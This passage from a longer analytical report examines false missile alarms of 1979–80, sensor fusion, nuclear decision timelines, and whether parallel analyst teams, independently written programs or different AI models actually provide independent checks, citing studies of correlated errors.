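If the two streams share all their errors, the second alarm adds no information. The table also shows how much the officer's conclusion depends on what they believed beforehand. Two alarms that leave even odds of an attack in a calm period look nearly conclusive to an officer who already expects one, and that near-certainty is unjustified if the expectation was wrong.

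An officer learns even more from a second sensor when it detects nothing. If each kind of sensor detects 99% of attacks, a satellite alarm with no radar detection is a real attack only about one time in 100,000. The officer can draw this conclusion only once a missile should have come into the radar's view, which takes some minutes.

### Mount Hebo and the Kuriles

The Mount Hebo radar was one of three on the West Coast. When it raised its false alarm on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's duty officer looked for confirmation that would have come from another radar, not from a different kind of sensor. Odom's memo mentions no satellite data. An infrared satellite could have helped with the more basic question of whether anyone had fired a rocket.

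Officers could not answer that question from NORAD's "high confidence" alone, because a radar can work perfectly and they may still have to find out what it has detected. A few weeks earlier, Odom wrote, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. It was accurately tracking an object that was falling out of orbit.

The cause of the Mount Hebo alarm was hard to establish even afterward. Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), written two days after the alarm, reported no evidence of a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object was one possible explanation, but further investigation had made it "look less probable", partly because the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit, and the National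 Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also describes the cause as a space object. The senators may have had a later technical finding, but they did not explain what had resolved the earlier doubts.

The alarm of March 1980 began with real missiles, which Soviet forces fired from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. (Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater mention four.) The "fan" that reached North America was the area where the computers estimated one of them might land. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on March 14. The threat assessment conference began two minutes later, as the president's airborne command post started to roll. It ended after five minutes, when officers learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers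 might have avoided the conference but were prudent to hold it.

Satellites and radars could both have reported correctly that missiles were in the air, so confirmation from a second kind of sensor would not have shown that this launch was harmless. In the terms of the worked example, a training launch is a shared cause of alarm. Neither sensor is at fault, so better sensors will not make it rarer. Officers needed to know where the missiles were going. In other cases they may need to know whether an exercise is under way, or whether the adversary has any reason to attack.

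Launches of this sort are common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles during a quiet shift at the Colorado base that handles the satellite data, and notes that recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Confirming that a missile is coming also does not reveal what it carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* distinguishes missile warning from the detection of nuclear explosions, and points to American interest in long-range missiles with conventional warheads.

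### Merging the two streams

The American system already merges sensor data and compares it with intelligence. According to the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, voice conferences with the sensor sites then help officers judge whether the warning on their automated displays is valid. The calls let officers check the warning without relying on the merged data, provided the people at each site are looking at their own sensor's data.

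Advocates of fusion, the merging of data from several sensors, want to go further. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that defending the country requires a "fully integrated capability" to fuse indications of attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues for using AI. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. Agahi gives no measured reduction in false alarms, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a system with data on the falling rocket body might have settled the Mount Hebo alarm in seconds.

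In a merged system, one sensor's false alarm can make another sensor appear to confirm it. Suppose a satellite reports a false launch. The software predicts where the missile should be and searches the radar data there more sensitively, so a faint echo that it would normally ignore now counts as a track. Because it has already predicted a missile there, it is also more likely to attribute the echo and the plume seen by the satellite to the same object. The officer sees one missile, two kinds of sensor and a high confidence score, although the radar detection depended on the satellite's. A model trained on both kinds of data could also learn one mistaken pattern and apply it to both.

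A simpler version of this problem is counting one report twice. STRATCOM's instruction describes sending the same message over fast and slow routes and using software to remove the duplicate. It uses the term "double release" for reporting a single missile under two track numbers, and requires crews to cancel one of them immediately.

Fusion can reduce false alarms yet make two simultaneous alarms weaker evidence of an attack, because the sensors may share more errors. In the calm-period example, suppose that fusion cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, but that 10% of those remaining appear in both streams. The chance that a single alarm means an attack rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and crews have far fewer alarms to sort through. But the chance of an attack when both sensors alarm falls to 9%, from 50% when their errors were independent. Fusion would match that 50%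 only if about 1% of the remaining false alarms were shared. If the existing sensors already shared 1% of their errors, though, the officer would lose nothing, since two alarms meant only an 8% chance of attack before fusion. The case for fusion therefore depends on the rate of shared errors as well as the total error rate, and Agahi discusses only the total.

Military planners could have both a merged picture and separate displays. Each kind of sensor would need its own route to the command post that bypassed the merging system, so a second window on the same screen would not be enough. In 1980 the satellites and Pave Paws had such routes, but the northern radars did not. Some processing is unavoidable, since even the "direct" displays of 1980 showed computed results, but the software for each kind of sensor would have to work without cues, training data or changes in sensitivity from the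 other. The separate displays would also have to show detections that the merging system had discarded, and someone trained to read them would have to do so before seeing the merged picture.

Operating experience could not show whether the separation was working, because false double alarms would be too rare. At the rates in the example, independent sensors would produce one about every 2,700 years, and sensors that shared 1% of their errors would produce one about every 250 years. Engineers would have to insert faults into one stream during tests and check that the other raised no alarm.

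## How many minutes are there for human checks?

In a missile attack, any human check, such as telephoning a radar site or asking a colleague to look at the data again, has to fit within the missiles' flight time. Two minute-by-minute schedules show how an intercontinental attack might use up that time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, sets out how American officers and the president would respond to a Russian launch. The other schedule, from *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress on where to put a new missile, is for a warning system that the United States might have built, not the one it had. The table counts minutes from the Russian or Soviet launch.

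| Step | Blair | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | Before 5 |
| Warning teams make a first assessment | 4 | 5 |
| President joins the conference | 4–9 | 10 |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 9–10 | No separate step |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | 15 |
| President decides | By 17 | By 20 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 18–27 | 20–30 |
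| First warheads land | 27–30 | 30 |

Both schedules are estimates. Their flight times are fairly similar, but they differ more on how much of that time the president would have. Blair gives him about seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than ten. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a range of zero to 20 minutes, with five to ten left once radars have shown where the warheads will land.

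Part of the difference comes from how long the missiles need to get away. On Blair's schedule, nearly ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the last launch. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), put Minuteman missiles at high altitude "about seven minutes" after the decision, though that figure may not cover the last missile to leave. If warheads land between minutes 27 and 30, the latest safe moment to decide is between minutes 17 and 23. That six-minute uncertainty is twice the time Blair gives the warning teams for their first assessment.

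Those teams have from minute 1 to minute 4 to report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America, using only satellite data. If they report medium or high confidence, officers contact the president, and STRATCOM's commander may finish briefing him before any radar has detected a missile. This supports Hays's view that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Confirmation from a second kind of sensor would arrive while the president was already considering how to respond.

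Blair describes a conference in which advisers have little chance to disagree. Senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. STRATCOM, which would direct the retaliation, now also has a larger role in assessing the warning, although Hart and Goldwater had advised keeping those two jobs separate. Its commander might telephone the president directly, outside the formal conference.

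### An attack from submarines

A submarine can fire from much closer. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1981 that submarine-launched missiles could reach coastal targets such as Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the central United States in 8 to 15. The Congressional Research Service gives about 15 minutes for missiles launched near American shores. The next table combines the 1981 flight times with the opening steps of Blair's schedule.

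| | Coastal target | Inland target |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 5–10 minutes | 8–15 minutes |
| Time left after the first assessment, at minute 4 | 1–6 minutes | 4–11 minutes |
| Time left after the president's briefing, at minute 10 | None | 0–5 minutes |

If the missiles were heading for Washington, they might arrive before the president's briefing ended. If they were heading for missile silos and took 15 minutes to arrive, he would have to make his decision between minutes 5 and 8 for the American missiles to escape destruction, which is before Blair's briefing begins. The 1981 study assumed that Soviet submarines near the coast could not threaten the silos in this way because their missiles were too few and too inaccurate, and that they would attack command posts and communications while land-based missiles followed to hit the silos.

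Hart and Goldwater warned in their U.S. Senate report that such an attack could also soon destroy sensors needed for checking. Some weapons could allow no time for checks. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection until they hit.

In one scenario from the 1981 study, the president hears at minute 5 that missiles are approaching Washington and authorizes retaliation only if they destroy the city. He dies, sensors confirm nuclear explosions at minute 12, and an airborne command post carries out his order at minute 15. Such a conditional order leaves time between the decision and the launch to check the warning against evidence that sunlight or a faulty chip is very unlikely to produce. But military officers, with no president to consult, must judge whether the condition has been met.

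### Checks that cost minutes and checks that cost people

The first assessment, the conference, the president's decision and the launch are on the critical path, so spending two more minutes on the assessment leaves the president two fewer to decide. Other work can happen at the same time as these steps. For example, officers can hold a conference while the missiles climb into the radars' view. A check done in parallel takes no time from the president if its result arrives before he needs it.

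A second analyst cell could work in parallel with the first without adding delay. Satellites already send their data to several command posts at once, and in Blair's account teams at both NORAD and STRATCOM must report their confidence by minute 4. These two teams could be the beginning of a parallel assessment, although Blair does not say whether either team hears the other's answer first. A second cell that began at minute 1 could also report by minute 4. If it began only after the first team had reported, and the conference waited for it, the check would take three more minutes.

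The cell could also keep working after minute 4 and send its result to the conference. On Blair's schedule, this gives it up to 16 minutes before the president has to decide, five times as long as the first team gets. It would need a guaranteed way to interrupt the conference, so that a correct answer at minute 12, for example, reaches the participants in time.

Most of the cost is staffing. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. A cell of three would therefore need at least 13 people, before allowing for leave, illness and training. A minimum staffing requirement would keep those seats filled without using any time during an alarm.

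Disagreement between the teams could still cause delay. If they have to settle their differences before reporting, the report must again wait for the second team. Reporting both answers with a brief reason, such as "NORAD high, second cell no," would be quicker. The president would then know that the evidence was in dispute, but he would have to decide what to do about it. Commanders could agree in advance which steps to hold back when the teams disagree.

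The original crew must finish its re-derivation within the three minutes before the first report. A short version seems possible, because in the 1979 and 1980 alarms, officers who already had direct sensor data in front of them noticed inconsistencies within a minute or two. A crew that had to find the data first, or remember how to read it, would probably run out of time. A second team working in parallel would have to do any longer reconstruction of the tracks.

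Written dissent is too slow for either kind of attack, because someone would have to draft it, send it and get a senior official to read it while the missiles were in flight. A spoken objection takes ten seconds, but Blair's account of advisers who wait to be asked suggests that the script needs to include a time for it. The script could require the officer reporting the confidence level to say whether anyone on duty disagrees. Written dissent is still useful before an alarm, when officials have time to act on it, for example by changing a badly chosen alert threshold.

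In a submarine attack, only the fastest checks remain useful. A parallel cell could still report at minute 4, but a result at minute 12 might come too late for anyone in Washington to act on.

### When there are days

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time for a nuclear decision. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, and reported the results in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019). They interviewed 33 specialists, tested ideas in a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises, but acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective.

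They distinguished decisions that must be made within minutes from those that can take hours or days. They thought the United States was most likely to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war where an adversary had already used one. The president might feel pressure to respond within hours or days but would face no fixed deadline.

Strategic warning also usually allows this much time, which is enough for all four measures. A second team can study the original satellite images without seeing the first team's report. Analysts can form their own view before reading the software's conclusion, and anyone who disagrees can write down why. The National Security Council can then hear both sides.

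The wording of a machine's output can affect how an analyst checks it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fueled. It could label the activity "fueling" or "preparing to launch." "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence. "Preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about intent. An analyst with a day to spare could challenge that conclusion by asking whether the same unit fuels missiles every autumn for an exercise.

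Answering that question requires people who know the unit's routine. During the Cold War, American watch teams tracked the everyday behavior of Soviet nuclear forces, which helped them notice unusual activity. Chambers and colleagues reported that this attention had declined and recommended rebuilding it so that officials could start preparing before any launch.

They recognized that better early intelligence could lead officials to read too much into an adversary's actions, but considered the danger limited because strategic warning should prompt planning rather than an attack. This underestimates the danger, because a mistaken strategic warning also changes how officers interpret the next missile alarm. In the earlier worked example, the same pair of alarms could mean an 8% chance of attack in a calm period and 90% in a crisis. If analysts had wrongly reported a crisis, officers could put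 the chance of attack at 90% when it was really 8%. Taking time to check strategic warnings therefore also helps officers judge a missile alarm correctly in the few minutes they have.

### Would AI buy time for deliberation?

STRATCOM wants AI to speed up human decisions, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon calls this aim "decision advantage." The argument that this would help human judgment is that people will have longer to think if machines process the data sooner. Chambers and colleagues make a similar case for better sensors, suggesting that the time saved could be used to consult advisers and compare options.

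They estimate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. On Blair's timeline, satellites detect the launch within a minute, and no software can help radar detect a missile before it rises into view.

Software could shorten some of the later steps. If it made the first assessment instantly, the president would gain three minutes, but the crew would lose the time it uses to check the warning, and the crew is best placed to find a fault. Chambers and colleagues list evaluation by human analysts first among the safeguards against false alarms.

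Saving time elsewhere would not involve that trade-off. Connecting the conference takes up to five minutes in Blair's account, and some of that delay might be avoidable. Chambers and colleagues describe a display, in development in 2019, that would let a president grasp the situation faster than a voice briefing would. Neither change requires AI to judge whether the attack is real, although a flawed display could mislead everyone who sees it.

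AI might also settle false alarms sooner, so that fewer reach a conference. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, but could also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. When a test was mistaken for an attack in November 1979, the direct satellite and radar data showed nothing. An AI could have noticed that these data contradicted the simulated attack, but only if it received them separately. The article therefore goes too far when it argues that, because a realistic simulation supplies all the data a real attack would, an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the test for a real attack.

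There is little evidence about how commanders would use any extra minutes. The best historical comparison is the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of northern radars the United States built around 1960. The National Security Archive reports that the system gave commanders 15 minutes' notice of an attack, and that this notice gave them a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. In 1959, Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised the White House, had already written that earlier detection could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. The United States later wrote launch on warning into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It therefore used at least some of the time the new sensors provided to create a faster launch option.

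In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system reportedly meant to let its leaders wait before retaliating. It would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then wait for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it would pass launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. Depp and Scharre explain that leaders who trusted the system could take longer over a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed. However, an error in the system could itself lead to nuclear war.

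American procedures have moved slightly toward discussion. Chambers and colleagues found that conference scripts had become more conversational and that training focused less on an all-out attack. They do not attribute either change to AI or faster warning. No public study appears to have measured whether crews with faster software spend longer checking or report sooner.

The Arms Control Association expects AI to leave less time for human judgment because it will speed up warfare as a whole. A crisis that once allowed days of analysis could allow only hours, although a missile's flight time will not get shorter. Both sides would then need their faster software just to keep up, and neither would have gained time to deliberate.

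If commanders want people to have the minutes that the software saves, they will have to reserve them. They could require the second cell to report before anyone declared high confidence, and keep minute 4 as the earliest time for that declaration even if the software finished in one minute. Bomber crews could begin preparing in the meantime. Without such a rule, officers would have to explain why they waited, but not why they passed on the computer's answer immediately.

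### Not relying on launch on warning

A president who waits until after an attack to respond is not bound by the missiles' flight time and can take hours or days to establish who attacked and decide what to do. Most of the pressure to decide sooner comes from land-based missiles, because they sit in fixed silos and cannot escape an attack. Bombers can take off if warned in time, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a country without such vulnerable missiles would have no need to launch on warning, although the article takes no position on whether to scrap them. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

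Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option. They think Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if the missiles it hopes to destroy might be launched before its warheads arrive. They also argue that a president's ability to retaliate within minutes makes an attack harder for an adversary to control. They consider such a strike extremely unlikely, but it would threaten the United States' survival.

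Defenders also say the president does not have to use the option. The Council on Foreign Relations summarizes their case that American forces can withstand a first attack and that presidents need not rely on launching during one. Chambers and colleagues say this has been American policy across several administrations. They consider a large launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, partly because officers have identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision.

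We can learn little from that record about a convincing false alarm during a war. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Others want a smaller change, which is to add an explicit option to delay to the plans. The president can already wait, but a written option would show him waiting as a choice alongside the strikes.

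The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an attack could disrupt communications so badly that the first few minutes of sensor data would remain the best available for a long time. A president who waited might therefore learn little more about the attacker's aims. But he would find out whether the attack was real, because no explosions would follow a false alarm. Half an hour is long enough to reveal errors like those of 1979 and 1980.

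He might still feel pressed to act if he expected to be killed or cut off from his forces. Giving up launch on warning would therefore allow more time to decide only if a successor could take command and communications survived. Chambers and colleagues recommend making both the forces and the command system more survivable, though they would keep the option of a prompt launch.

Even if the president intended to wait, officers would still need to make a quick first assessment, because bombers must leave their bases and the president must reach safety before the warheads land. A provisional judgment at minute 4 would be enough for those steps, since both can be reversed. The movements could alarm an adversary, but the second cell could keep examining the evidence without a launch deadline.

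## Are parallel teams independent if they share software?

A second team that keeps working after the first team reports is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If shared software shows both teams a missile that does not exist, fifteen more minutes with the same display may not help the second team much. If the second team then agrees with the first, the president hears two assessments based on the same mistake. Public accounts do not make clear how much data and software the assessment teams at NORAD and STRATCOM share.

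### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose several analysts each estimate the number of missiles in a raid, and an officer averages their estimates. If their errors are unrelated, some will guess high and others low, and each extra analyst improves the average. But if the same thing has misled them all, adding more analysts won't remove that shared error from the average.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one analyst's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Let n analysts be equally accurate, each with an error variance (a measure of spread) of σ², and let every pair have the same correlation. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent analysts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

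m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five analysts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent analysts. Adding more analysts with the same correlation raises this figure toward a limit of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 2 analysts | 5 analysts | 10 analysts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
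| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging estimates from two analysts whose errors correlate at 0.3 is about as accurate as averaging estimates from ten whose errors correlate at 0.6. A commander with two analysts and money for eight more might therefore do better to spend it on giving the two different sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly when the sources depend on each other. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and the formula applies to averages of numerical estimates.

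Whether a warning is real is a yes-or-no question, and for that engineers have a more suitable model. Suppose two checks each fail to catch a false alarm 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail in one case in 10,000. The beta-factor model assumes instead that a fraction β of each check's failures comes from a cause that defeats the other check as well. If p is the chance that a given check fails, then

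chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at one tenth, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.108%. That is roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third check exposed to the same causes would reduce the figure only to 0.100%. Halving β instead would reduce it to 0.059%.

About one tenth of equipment failures typically have a common cause, according to Jones (2025) in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, which advises that more than two or three identical units usually add little. The nuclear industry has led the development of methods for dealing with such failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, but even there the shared fraction is hard to estimate. Watson and Edwards (1979), who studied nuclear, aviation and chemical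 plants, reported general difficulty in judging how much common-mode failures weaken redundant safety systems. There seems to be no public estimate of the shared fraction for two teams of warning analysts.

### Programs written by people who never spoke

A spare pump is useful because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but a spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. In the 1970s, engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and a vote among their outputs decides the result. This method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

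Knight and Leveson used a simple version of missile defense as their task. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threatening object, and if so signal the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

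Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. By chance, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

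About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students did this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is either 180 degrees or zero when the points are in line, but more than one of them checked for only one of those values. Knight and Leveson suggested that certain parts of any problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

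Analysts who have no contact and share no bad habits can still make errors on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 99 cases in 100 are so easy that no analyst gets them wrong, and on the remaining one each analyst has an even chance of error. Each analyst is then wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors were independent overall, two analysts would both be wrong in 0.0025% of cases, but they are both wrong on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.25% of all cases, a hundred times as often. In missile warning, the hard cases might be a rocket body falling out of orbit or a faint track near the edge of a radar's view. An adversary who wanted to deceive the system would look for such cases.

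Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment does have limits. Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. A program also counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only one was the launch decision. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

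Their own tables support that caution. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. A second program was therefore right in about 98% of the cases where the first was wrong. If failures had been independent, it would have been right in about 99.95%, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36. Separate work in a parallel cell can therefore catch most errors even when failures are far from independent. But these programs had little in common beyond the specification, a supplied function for comparing numbers and the difficulty of the problem, whereas two teams that share their main software are less independent from the start.

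### Two people at one display

The closest evidence on people comes from aviation. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids that sometimes made mistakes. They separately counted two forms of automation bias: omission errors, where people miss what the automation does not flag, and commission errors, where people follow its advice even when other information contradicts it.

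The crews did no better than the individuals on either commission or omission errors. Some participants had training on automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If the same is true in a warning center, a second person at the console would offer little protection against a missile that the software had failed to mark, and training on automation bias would not help either.

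This experiment did not test a parallel cell, because the crew members worked together with the same aids. It supports separating the teams only indirectly, by showing how little a second person adds without separation. One possible reason is that each crew member leaves the checking to the other. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who each had to identify some helicopters. The second could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

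### Would a different AI model help?

If AI does more of the assessment, commanders could give the second cell a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

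| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random figures are a low bar, because question writers include tempting wrong answers and two people who had never met would often fall for the same one. It is more worrying that changing suppliers helped so little. Among the HuggingFace models, having the same developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by about eight. On Helm, having the same developer added only two. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Goel and others that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

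In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that level, five models would be worth about 1.4 independent ones under the effective-number formula. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because any mistake by the human rater would show up as an error shared by every model.

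Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade the others. It tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A commander who used a second model to approve the first one's assessments would have the same problem.

These were general language models answering exam questions, not classifying infrared plumes, and they are now old. But because the more accurate models shared more of their errors, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more varied. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one ordinary program now that language models write code cheaply. N versions used to cost about N times as much as one. Having similar models write them all will lower the price, but the versions may share more mistakes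 than the 27 students' versions did.

### Landau's case for duplication, and Sagan's reply

The political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, begins with an emergency landing he experienced, in which the pilot made up for a rudder problem with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government agencies should work the same way, though administrators of his day treated overlapping offices as waste. He argued that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

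The procurement blog Acquisition Talk reproduces the main passages in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) and *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that enough unreliable parts can make up a system of any desired reliability. He concluded that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" would yield "geometric increases in reliability." Jonathan Bendor, quoted by Farnam Street, illustrates this with car brakes. If one braking circuit fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. Acquisition Talk also calculates the opposite case, a chain of 100 steps that must all succeed. If each step is 99% reliable, the whole chain works only 37% of the time.

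Bendor makes clear that his numbers hold only if the circuits are independent. Landau also wanted competing strategies to run "both simultaneously and separately." Citing him in support of a second team at the same screen ignores his requirement that the strategies run separately.

Scott Sagan, whose criticism of the warning system after the 1979 alarm came up earlier, replied to this way of thinking in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). His subject was whether to put more guards at nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Institutional Investor summarizes his three reasons why extra safeguards can make things worse:

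- They make the system more complex and add new ways for it to fail. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose them all, but more likely to have one explode.
- People, unlike machine parts, know about each other and may slacken. In research on bystanders, a lone witness to a crime called the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness made any one of them less likely to call.
- People who feel safer take more risks.

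Sagan turned the bystander figures into a model of guards. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed only the second assumption, so that each new guard took away either 15% or 5% of whatever effectiveness the others had left. The table gives the chance that at least one person does the job under each assumption.

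| People | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: lose 15% of the remainder | Bunn: lose 5% of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second person helps under all three assumptions. Sagan's argument counts against adding people only when the numbers are larger, and only if people slacken as steeply as he supposes. Bunn thought this implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces whose effectiveness evidently does not fall to zero. He also noted that there were no public data on how much guards actually slacken as their numbers grow, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for shared failures and slackening, but not for overconfidence. A simulation can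 show that an argument is consistent, but not that guards behave as it assumes.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) had meanwhile addressed the same weakness in the older theory, which treated each agency's effort as fixed. In its model, agencies choose how hard to work, so one may leave the job to another. Much then depends on whether anyone can tell who did the work. A bystander in a crowd can do nothing without being noticed, but this is much harder for a team that has to record its answer before it hears the other team's, because an examiner can later compare both answers with what happened. Sagan's objection is therefore a reason to record separate answers, and it applies most strongly when several people sign one assessment.

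### What an independent cell would need

Planners could separate a cell from the main crew in its data, its software, its training and its reporting line.

To avoid shared software errors, the data would have to bypass the merging software, as the satellite and Pave Paws data did on their way to SAC in 1980. A separate route would require paying for communication lines, receiving equipment and people to maintain them. It would also give an intruder or a stray test message another way in, which is Sagan's point about complexity. Both teams would still depend on the same satellites, so sunlight glinting off a cloud would show up in both teams' data. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram separately are likewise limited by what is in the image. A team that used only radar would avoid that satellite error, but on Blair's schedule it would have no data to assess until minute 10.

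Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, and any error in it could have reached all 27 programs. The cell's software should therefore have its own specification as well as its own supplier, and preferably a different method. If the main system uses a trained classifier, for instance, the cell could use fixed physical rules about how hot a plume is and how a missile moves. That would roughly double the development cost, and the simpler program might be less sensitive. Some cases would still be hard for both programs. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers of both systems would have to rely on test launches and simulations, and probably on many of the same ones.

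The cell's analysts also have to contribute something their software does not, such as asking whether a test is running. If they merely approve its output, the cell adds a second computer's assessment but no human judgment, despite the expense of its staff.

Separate training would mean different instructors, manuals and practice scenarios. Its main drawback is that a small, separately trained cell may be less skilled and may have trouble filling in for the main crew. Some loss of skill would be worth accepting in exchange for more independent errors. Suppose the main crew is wrong in 1% of cases. If a cell with the same training is also wrong in 1% of cases and repeats half of the crew's errors, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. If a separately trained cell is wrong in 5% of cases, but independently of the crew, both are wrong in only 0.05% of cases, a tenth as often.

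It would also disagree with the crew in about 6% of cases, compared with 1% for the better-trained cell. At the 1979–80 rate of about two possible threats a week, that means a disagreement roughly every two months instead of once a year, and the cell would be wrong in most of them. Officers might soon stop listening to it, so a cell has to be reasonably accurate as well as different.

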